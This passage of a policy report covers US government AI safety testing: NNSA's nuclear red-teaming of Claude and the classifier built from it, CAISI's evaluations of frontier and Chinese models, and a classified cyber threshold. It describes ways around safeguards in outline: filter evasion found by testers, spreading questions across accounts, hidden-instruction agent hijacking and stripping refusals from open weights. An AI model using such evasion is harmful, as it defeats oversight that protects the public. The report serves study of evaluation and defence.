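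A utility that sells no technology services to the government has no such duty. CISA "strongly encourages" everyone outside the federal government to take similar steps, its acting director, Nick Andersen, said in MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Update Their Vulnerability Management Policies*. Executive Order 14409 offers operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities help getting cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how the government will pay for that help.

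On November 30, 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. CISA had responded to numerous incidents, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, but did not say how many. It said the agents used familiar methods against known kinds of weakness, only faster and on more targets. It urged every organisation to fix high-risk flaws quickly and pointed to Directive 26-04 for the method. The directive was mandatory for federal agencies but only advice for private operators.

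## Nuclear risk: how Energy Department tests led to a safeguard inside a chatbot

Homeland Security's 2024 report on AI and weapons left nuclear threats largely to the Energy Department. Starting in 2024, specialists at the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested a commercial chatbot, Claude, for dangerous nuclear knowledge. They then helped its developer, Anthropic, build a safeguard to detect suspicious conversations, though no law required the company to take part.

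### Why a company cannot write the list itself

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of enriched uranium and plutonium. Unlike an ordinary military secret, which an official has to classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out from public sources. It stays secret until the government releases it. In 1979 the government used the act to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its writer had relied on unclassified material. The government dropped the case after others published similar information.

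To block dangerous answers, an AI developer's staff need to know which details would help a bomb-maker and which are in any physics textbook. The people who can tell the two apart with authority have seen the classified designs, and they can share what they know only with someone who has the right clearance and a need to know it. Some developers employ cleared staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* mentions researchers with clearances who advise the laboratories on AI safety. But even a cleared employee could not copy a classified list into software that runs on a company's ordinary servers.

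A company can test its own chatbot by asking it about nuclear weapons, but it cannot check the answers against classified facts, and an answer that sounds expert may contain an error that only a weapons designer would notice. In its December 2024 safety report for the o1 model, OpenAI acknowledged that using no classified information in its tests limited what it could assess, and wrote that a comprehensive assessment would need the Energy Department's help.

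### What the White House asked for

Section 4.1(b) of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to plan the department's AI evaluation tools and testbeds. A testbed is a controlled setting where people can try out and attack an AI system without doing damage. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), the tools had to show whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, non-proliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. The department also had to develop "model guardrails", technical safeguards in the product, to reduce those risks. This assignment was unusually practical, since most of the order's other safety tasks called for guidelines or reports.

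A year later the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave CAISI the lead on voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It gave the Energy Department the lead on testing for nuclear risk.

The memorandum gave NNSA 120 days, until February 21, 2025, to seek a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of nuclear and radiological risks. It called for computer systems that could run classified and unclassified tests, regularly updated automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers, and legal and technical means of moving companies' models into NNSA facilities quickly. By April 22 the department was to complete its first evaluations, each within 30 days of receiving the model. It had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate,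 after further training that might make them more capable. Such training may also defeat safeguards that hold in the original version.

The department's first annual assessment was due by July 21, 2025. In it, the department had to summarise the results, judge whether the testing methods were adequate and recommend any corrective action, including steps to keep Restricted Data from getting out. The assessment went to the president through the national security adviser, and the memorandum did not call for a public version.

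President Trump revoked the executive order before any of these three dates, but the Energy Department kept the role. Its *AI* page states that the department, through NNSA, leads the government's safety testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. The memorandum had made that testing voluntary for developers, so NNSA needed a company willing to provide its model.

### A year of red-teaming

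Anthropic was already cooperating with NNSA, which began red-teaming the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before the memorandum, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA's staff posed as people trying to misuse the model, for example to get help with a weapon. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. There, they could ask questions and judge answers that they could not have discussed on an ordinary computer.

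Neither side disclosed the findings. Secrecy is reasonable because a published list of a model's worst answers would be a guide for misuse, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether NNSA found serious weaknesses or almost none.

After about a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. A list of banned terms would not do this, because a student asking how a reactor works and a would-be bomb-maker may use many of the same words. NNSA wrote the indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive, so the company could use the weapons specialists' judgement without seeing the secrets behind it.

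Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The company compares it to an email spam filter. The classifier scans conversations as they happen and flags those that appear to be about building weapons.

NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected answers. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. The company describes this exchange between a security agency and a private firm as harder than the technical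 work.

### What "96 percent" covers

In August 2025, Anthropic announced the classifier, which had labelled 96.2 percent of the test prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

These three figures are enough to estimate the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2 percent of harmful prompts it missed, which made up 3.8 percent of the whole test, so about 73 percent of all prompts (0.038 ÷ 0.052) must have been harmful. In a test of exactly 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed 11.

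The overall accuracy depends heavily on that mix. If only 1 percent of the prompts had been harmful, the same classifier would have scored more than 99.9 percent, and one that never flagged anything would have scored 99 percent. The detection rate and the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts flagged, are more informative but easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2 percent as harmless conversations marked as harmful, and was later corrected.

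The absence of false positives is limited evidence, because the test had only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of such prompts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. Anthropic also wrote the prompts itself, with clear right answers, and revised the classifier between rounds. It does not say whether the final score came from prompts that were new to the classifier. The company called the testing preliminary.

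### False alarms across millions of conversations

In real use, almost every conversation is harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose users hold 10 million conversations, of which 10,000 touch on nuclear subjects and 100 are attempts to get help with a weapon. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic has not published the real ones. At a detection rate of 94.8 percent, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 attempts. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

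| Harmless conversations that might trigger a false alarm | False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 0.1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Nuclear subjects only, 9,900 | 0.1% | about 10 | 9 in 10 |
| Nuclear subjects only, 9,900 | 3.7% | about 370 | 1 in 5 |
| Nuclear subjects during a news event, 99,900 | 3.7% | about 3,700 | 1 in 40 |

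The first row is probably too pessimistic, because a request for a recipe is unlikely to set off a nuclear classifier. The last row resembles what happened in 2025, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

Anthropic handled these mistakes with a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that the conversations were harmless. A second check like this makes a high rate of false alarms tolerable, provided it does not also dismiss real attempts. Anthropic has not said how often real attempts are dismissed.

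The company reports that the classifier works well on real conversations, but gives no error rates for them. The company's best example is a small accidental trial, in which the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. That is more convincing than a test set up by the classifier's builders, although the red-teamers were not necessarily trying to disguise what they wanted. A careful user could spread innocent-looking questions over many accounts, much as a buyer of dangerous DNA could split an order among suppliers.

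The classifier was experimental and monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic described a tool for finding misuse, so what the company does after flagging a conversation matters, and the published figures do not cover that stage.

### Whether the model had anything to hide

In October 2025, WIRED reported a more basic criticism from Heidy Khlaif, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies. She argued that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear information, NNSA's failure to extract any would not show that its questions were thorough, because the model might simply have had little to reveal. A classifier based on that result and on common nuclear knowledge would then be a poor substitute for real nuclear safeguards. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is building protections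 against risks before they appear, and that the classifier was an example.

Both arguments have some force. Khlaif's objection is hard to answer from the public record because the test results are secret, and a classifier's score on invented prompts shows only that it recognises certain questions, not that Claude could have answered them. But a developer that waited for proof of danger would have to build its safeguard after the dangerous model was in use. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was far weaker than those on sale in 2026, so a reassuring result for it would be weak evidence about its successors. Anthropic says it has continued to work with NNSA on evaluations.

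A second reason for doubt is that even with perfect instructions, a group cannot build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of leading AI developers, concludes that physical barriers and mature security arrangements "substantially mitigate" the risk that AI poses to nuclear materials and facilities, unlike in biology and computer security. The Forum still considers the risk worth assessing because AI could speed up existing threats, for instance by making it easier to plan an attack on a nuclear site.

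The Forum's members would pay for any new safeguard, which gives them a reason to describe the risk as limited. The argument about materials still holds, but it applies best to terrorists and lone individuals. If a government already has an enrichment plant, a chatbot that helped its engineers with weapon design would remove one of their remaining obstacles.

### Whether other developers followed

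Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, to use "if they choose". A spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily adopt it. The Forum now has an *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, in which member companies and outside experts discuss threats, evaluations and safeguards. The Forum publishes material only after specialists have reviewed it, to avoid spreading dangerous information or drawing attention to it.

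No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the NNSA indicators or a classifier built from them, though some may use them without saying so. The Forum's January 2026 update described uncertainty about which nuclear safeguards developers should build, so the industry had not settled on Anthropic's method five months after its release.

OpenAI expected its partnership with the Energy Department's national laboratories to lead to joint safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the most visible result so far is that government scientists use its products. In August 2025 Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers at all the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) laboratories share, according to the agency's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*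 (2025). That helps weapons scientists with their research but adds no safeguard to the public version of ChatGPT.

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies taking part through a task force called TRAINS (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such agreements could give NNSA access to more models, but giving testers access does not oblige a company to install a filter afterwards.

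Even if every AI company adopted the classifier, some use of AI models would go unmonitored. The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, where the company can watch the traffic, but anyone who downloads a model with openly available weights can run it on a private computer without the classifier.

### The break with Anthropic

The partnership ran into a political dispute in its second year. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had demanded use of Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. The president gave agencies six months to phase out the products.

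The order did not specifically mention safety tests. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Testing a model for dangerous knowledge means running it, so officials could have read the order as ending the red-teaming too. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced the outcome of the review.

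Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the government, but it would need NNSA's specialists to revise the indicators as models improve and users find new ways to phrase their questions. Neither side had a legal duty to continue the cooperation, and a dispute over military contracts put it in doubt.

### Money and testbeds

NNSA has also struggled to test models as quickly as the 2024 memorandum envisaged. The memorandum had asked the agency to seek the ability to do this rapidly by February 2025. In December 2025 the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, began a $28.4 million investment in NNSA. According to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, the agency's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats".

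Only one of the investment's three parts concerns AI models, and it is meant to let NNSA build, run and rigorously test them for nuclear security. Another will automate the mapping of wildfires, which can threaten nuclear sites, and the third will move a tool for assessing radiation emergencies to the cloud. The fund's project page does not show how the money is divided among the three parts. It lists 37 percent of the total as transferred and about $7.8 million as committed.

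In mid-2026 NNSA authorised its first cloud system for secret and Restricted Data, in collaboration with Amazon Web Services. The agency plans to use it for the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for applying AI to science. Such a system might also make it easier to bring in companies' models for testing, although NNSA did not give that as its purpose. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said the government "can no longer set the pace" in computing and could not keep up when purchases take five to seven years, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

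The department's testbeds, the other half of section 4.1(b), are also open to companies that have nothing to do with weapons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the department's cybersecurity office developed the Mjölnir AI Testbed for the energy sector. Utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors, laboratories and research organisations can upload a model and attack it. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that the testbed measures how easily an attacker could manipulate the model or make it leak information, and lets users compare models on the same tests. A utility choosing between two models for running part of its grid could find out which is harder to trick, and by how much.

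This partly fills a gap in Homeland Security's 2024 guidelines, which advised infrastructure operators to guard against attacks on their AI systems but gave them no way to measure the danger. Operators can still buy a model without testing it, or buy the weaker of the two. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* page describes testbeds as a service for developers and also lists work on testing models against cyber threats to the power grid.

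### No binding rule

Neither NNSA's tests nor the classifier has led to a binding rule. A developer may offer a chatbot to the public without a nuclear evaluation by the government or a nuclear filter.

The Energy Department could not impose either requirement on developers in general under its present powers. A separate commission has licensed even commercial reactors since the split of 1974. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. That provision targets people who knowingly reveal secrets, and would be hard to apply to a company whose chatbot pieced together a dangerous answer from public sources. It also does not require companies to test models beforehand.

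The department could require a safeguard in its contracts when it buys AI for the laboratories, though such a clause would normally cover only the product the government buys. Under SB 53, California could fine Anthropic if the company promised in its published safety framework to run its nuclear classifier and then broke the promise. Congress would have to pass a law to require nuclear-risk tests of every developer, such as the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would create a compulsory evaluation programme in the Energy Department.

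## Testing frontier models: from voluntary agreements to a classified threshold

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, checks frontier models for non-nuclear dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. Like NNSA, it depends on developers to provide their models voluntarily. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a second system, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, uses a secret test to decide which models the government wants to examine before release.

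### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and that other frontier developers had not signed. The institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), nevertheless published joint pre-release tests of one model from each company in late 2024.

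In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mandate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main contact in the government for voluntary testing and should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and looks for hidden backdoors in them. It is also meant to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This task is in tension with its testing work, because a centre that argues abroad for lighter rules has a reason to find American products safe.

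The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026, when NIST began calling AI "super intelligence". In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two sources who said that CAISI was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. By May 2026, when CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

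### How an evaluation works

CAISI can test a model under these agreements before and after release, and Edwards reports that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. If an ordinary chatbot refuses to explain how to attack a server, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have helped. Testers can use the unprotected version to find out what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and the protected version to find out how hard it is to get past them.

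Some tests are sets of questions with known answers. Others give the model software tools and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. Human red-teamers also try to defeat the model's safeguards.

NIST's staff know how to design a fair test and work out its margin of error, but other agencies employ the people who can judge whether an attack would work. In November 2024 the centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force to combine this expertise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI chairs the task force, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members develop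 tests and run joint red-teaming exercises in areas including chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats and conventional military uses.

Last, the testers tell the developer what they found. The fullest public account of this stage is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that guard its Claude models, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also gave them internal documents on how the filters worked and let them see the score a filter gave each attempt to get past it. During critical periods, Anthropic and the institutes talked every day.

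The government testers found several ways around the filters. Anthropic patched some of them one by one, but it redesigned the safeguard to stop one general method of attack, because a patch would have stopped only one version of it. Ordinary attackers cannot see the filter's scores, so some of these attacks would have been harder to find from outside. But testers with inside knowledge can find a weakness before someone else discovers it by luck.

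Anthropic has an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, and CAISI's contribution seems to have been less visible since. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding multiple vulnerabilities but credit none to CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, but developers don't have to act on its findings.

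Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as testers move from a single model to systems of several agents, because more variables can affect the result. A government test is therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one.

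### One assessment in detail: GLM-5.2

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights. CAISI could therefore test it without an agreement. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented servers, which also kept Z.ai from seeing the test questions. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with three American models (Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and with the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro. For these capability tests, Anthropic and OpenAI switched off outer safeguards such as filters, but their models kept their training to refuse some requests. The table gives the scores in percent.

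| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | not tested |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
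| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition maths) | 95.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition maths) | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.7 |

All five models scored at least 95 percent on each mathematics test, so those tests no longer separate them. The gaps are wide on the hacking and software tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and earns credit for each step towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned about half as much credit as GPT-5.5.

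PortBench is a private test that CAISI wrote, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. These statements could both be true, because developers know the standard tests well and may tune their models to them, even unintentionally. However, outsiders can't check whether a private test's questions are fair.

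CAISI uses item response theory to combine the scores, a method that designers of school examinations use to compare pupils who answered different questions. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises towards 1 as ability increases further. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91 percent of the time.

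Using 15 tests and 35 models, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By release date, the Chinese model was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. CAISI calculated hacking ability separately because using a single ability score means assuming that every model finds the same tasks hard. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

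### Safeguards on a model that anyone can download

In its safeguard tests, CAISI kept the protections that public users of the American models encounter. It added no filter to GLM-5.2, because someone who downloads the model would not have one either. The results fairly show what each user can get, but they compare one company's model with another company's model plus a filter.

The testers sent 30 requests for help with openly malicious hacking to GLM-5.2. It refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 steps each, which require the same kind of skill but have no stated criminal purpose. An attacker may therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger American model with its filters on.

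In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured how detailed the answers were but not whether they were right, so a confident wrong answer would count as dangerous.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI assistant reads while working for someone else. None of 31 published attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight models but easier than the American models. All these safeguard results are a minimum estimate of the danger, because anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can remove its tendency to refuse.

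CAISI and the British institute published a shorter joint test of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a week after its public release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

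GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint test, compared with 21.4 percent in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier. A difference of that size doesn't affect the ranking, but it could matter if a legal threshold fell between the two scores.

### Guidelines for evaluators and buyers

CAISI also writes guidance on testing, including drafts on how developers should manage the risk of misuse and how to run automated tests. According to NIST's summaries of two further documents from early 2026, AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, and AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems in monitoring AI after release.

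Suppose a model solves 75 percent of 489 programming problems. That score can be reported as its performance on those 489 problems, or as an estimate of its performance on similar problems that nobody has written yet. The margin of error is larger for the estimate, so two models with different scores on the 489 problems may be indistinguishable in general. A report that doesn't specify which of the two it gives can mislead a buyer even if its numbers are correct.

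In November 2024 the centre founded an international network of government testing bodies, whose members are now nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 the network published practices its members agreed on, along with open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents CAISI's part in the network as a way to promote American values and interests as well as better measurement.

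CAISI can have more direct influence through federal purchasing than through guidance. In 2026 it signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when agencies acquire AI through USAi, a shared platform for federal staff. An agency can decline to buy a model that performs poorly in testing, but the memorandum doesn't require testing for any contract.

CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that works on ways to analyse data without exposing it. These methods could let the government test a model without the developer handing it over or the government revealing its questions. In July, NIST opened a separate AI Technology Evaluation. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it will grade models on data that only NIST holds, much as NIST's face recognition test does.

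### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 created a testing system but assigned CAISI no part in it. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to finish the work and required them to consult several others, including the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST.

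The first task was to create a classified benchmarking process that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director (the White House's coordinator of cybersecurity policy), the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others from the Pentagon. The order lists NIST among those consulted about designing the system, but not among those consulted about individual models.

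The threshold concerns only hacking. It would not cover a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking, though CAISI might still test that model under its own agreements.

The second task was to create a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences. The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, which may come before the public release, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before the public release.

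The order states that section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing or government clearance of new models. It does not specify what happens if the NSA finds a covered model alarming. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Developers that take part may face more detailed questions about a model's design and training data.

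In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the framework a de facto licensing system. A developer may hesitate to refuse a voluntary review by a government that can act against a release, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic. Whether the framework works as a licensing system depends largely on terms that the public has not seen.

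### The framework nobody has published

The framework was due on August 1. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

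tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios reporting, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework. The White House said it was also working with a much larger group of companies and planned to present the framework to industry on August 4. The framework is supposed to cover confidentiality, protection against insiders, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. The criteria for covered models and the testing method would go only to developers and researchers who need them.

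At least one company, OpenAI, has submitted a model, Astra, for testing under the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The article also reports that nobody is required to publish test results or the names of participants. Reuters reported in October that CAISI has a role in the framework, but nobody has said publicly what that role is.

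Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and Commerce. It asked for the unclassified parts of the framework, the participants' names and the terms on which they take part. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that a White House spokesperson responded to calls for publication by saying the administration would not release material merely because it was unclassified.

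The two sides reached an agreement in September. But in early November, the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### A small centre with no permanent director

CAISI gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer estimates that Britain spends almost six times as much and employs more than three times as many people. By either estimate, the United States has most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their products.

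CAISI also lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been CAISI's acting director since then, and by early November the administration had not appointed a permanent one.

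Accounts of when CAISI stopped publishing need some care, because it published two major assessments after officials reportedly told it to stop.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 5 | NIST announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Later in May | Commerce removes the announcement from its website |
| Week after June 2 | The press reports that officials have told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments |
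| July 17 | CAISI publishes the GLM-5.2 assessment |
| July 23 | CAISI and the British institute publish the Kimi K3 test |
| August 12 | NIST updates the Kimi K3 page |
| November 8 | The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research |

The June report, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, is a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. It says National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials asked for the halt while the executive order was being put into effect, and that CAISI kept testing internally. CAISI (2026) finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it nine days later. Therefore, either the June instruction was narrower than the report suggested or officials allowed exceptions for Chinese models. No new assessment appears to have followed the one of Kimi K3,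 also released in July, and in late November the centre's page still listed GLM-5.2 under news.

CAISI used to measure how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but the July reports also left this out. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in autumn 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no such test. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick in August why CAISI had stopped publishing these findings. The White House's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to do this research and to publish it "as appropriate", which gives officials discretion to withhold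 it.

Slow publication is an older problem. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in early 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce's leaders hesitated. The official cites the Kimi K3 test as proof that the government can publish in days when it wants to.

CAISI has most recently come under pressure over who it reports to. On October 12, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the science office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI staff had been asked to report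 informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

### Who should set the threshold, and who should see it

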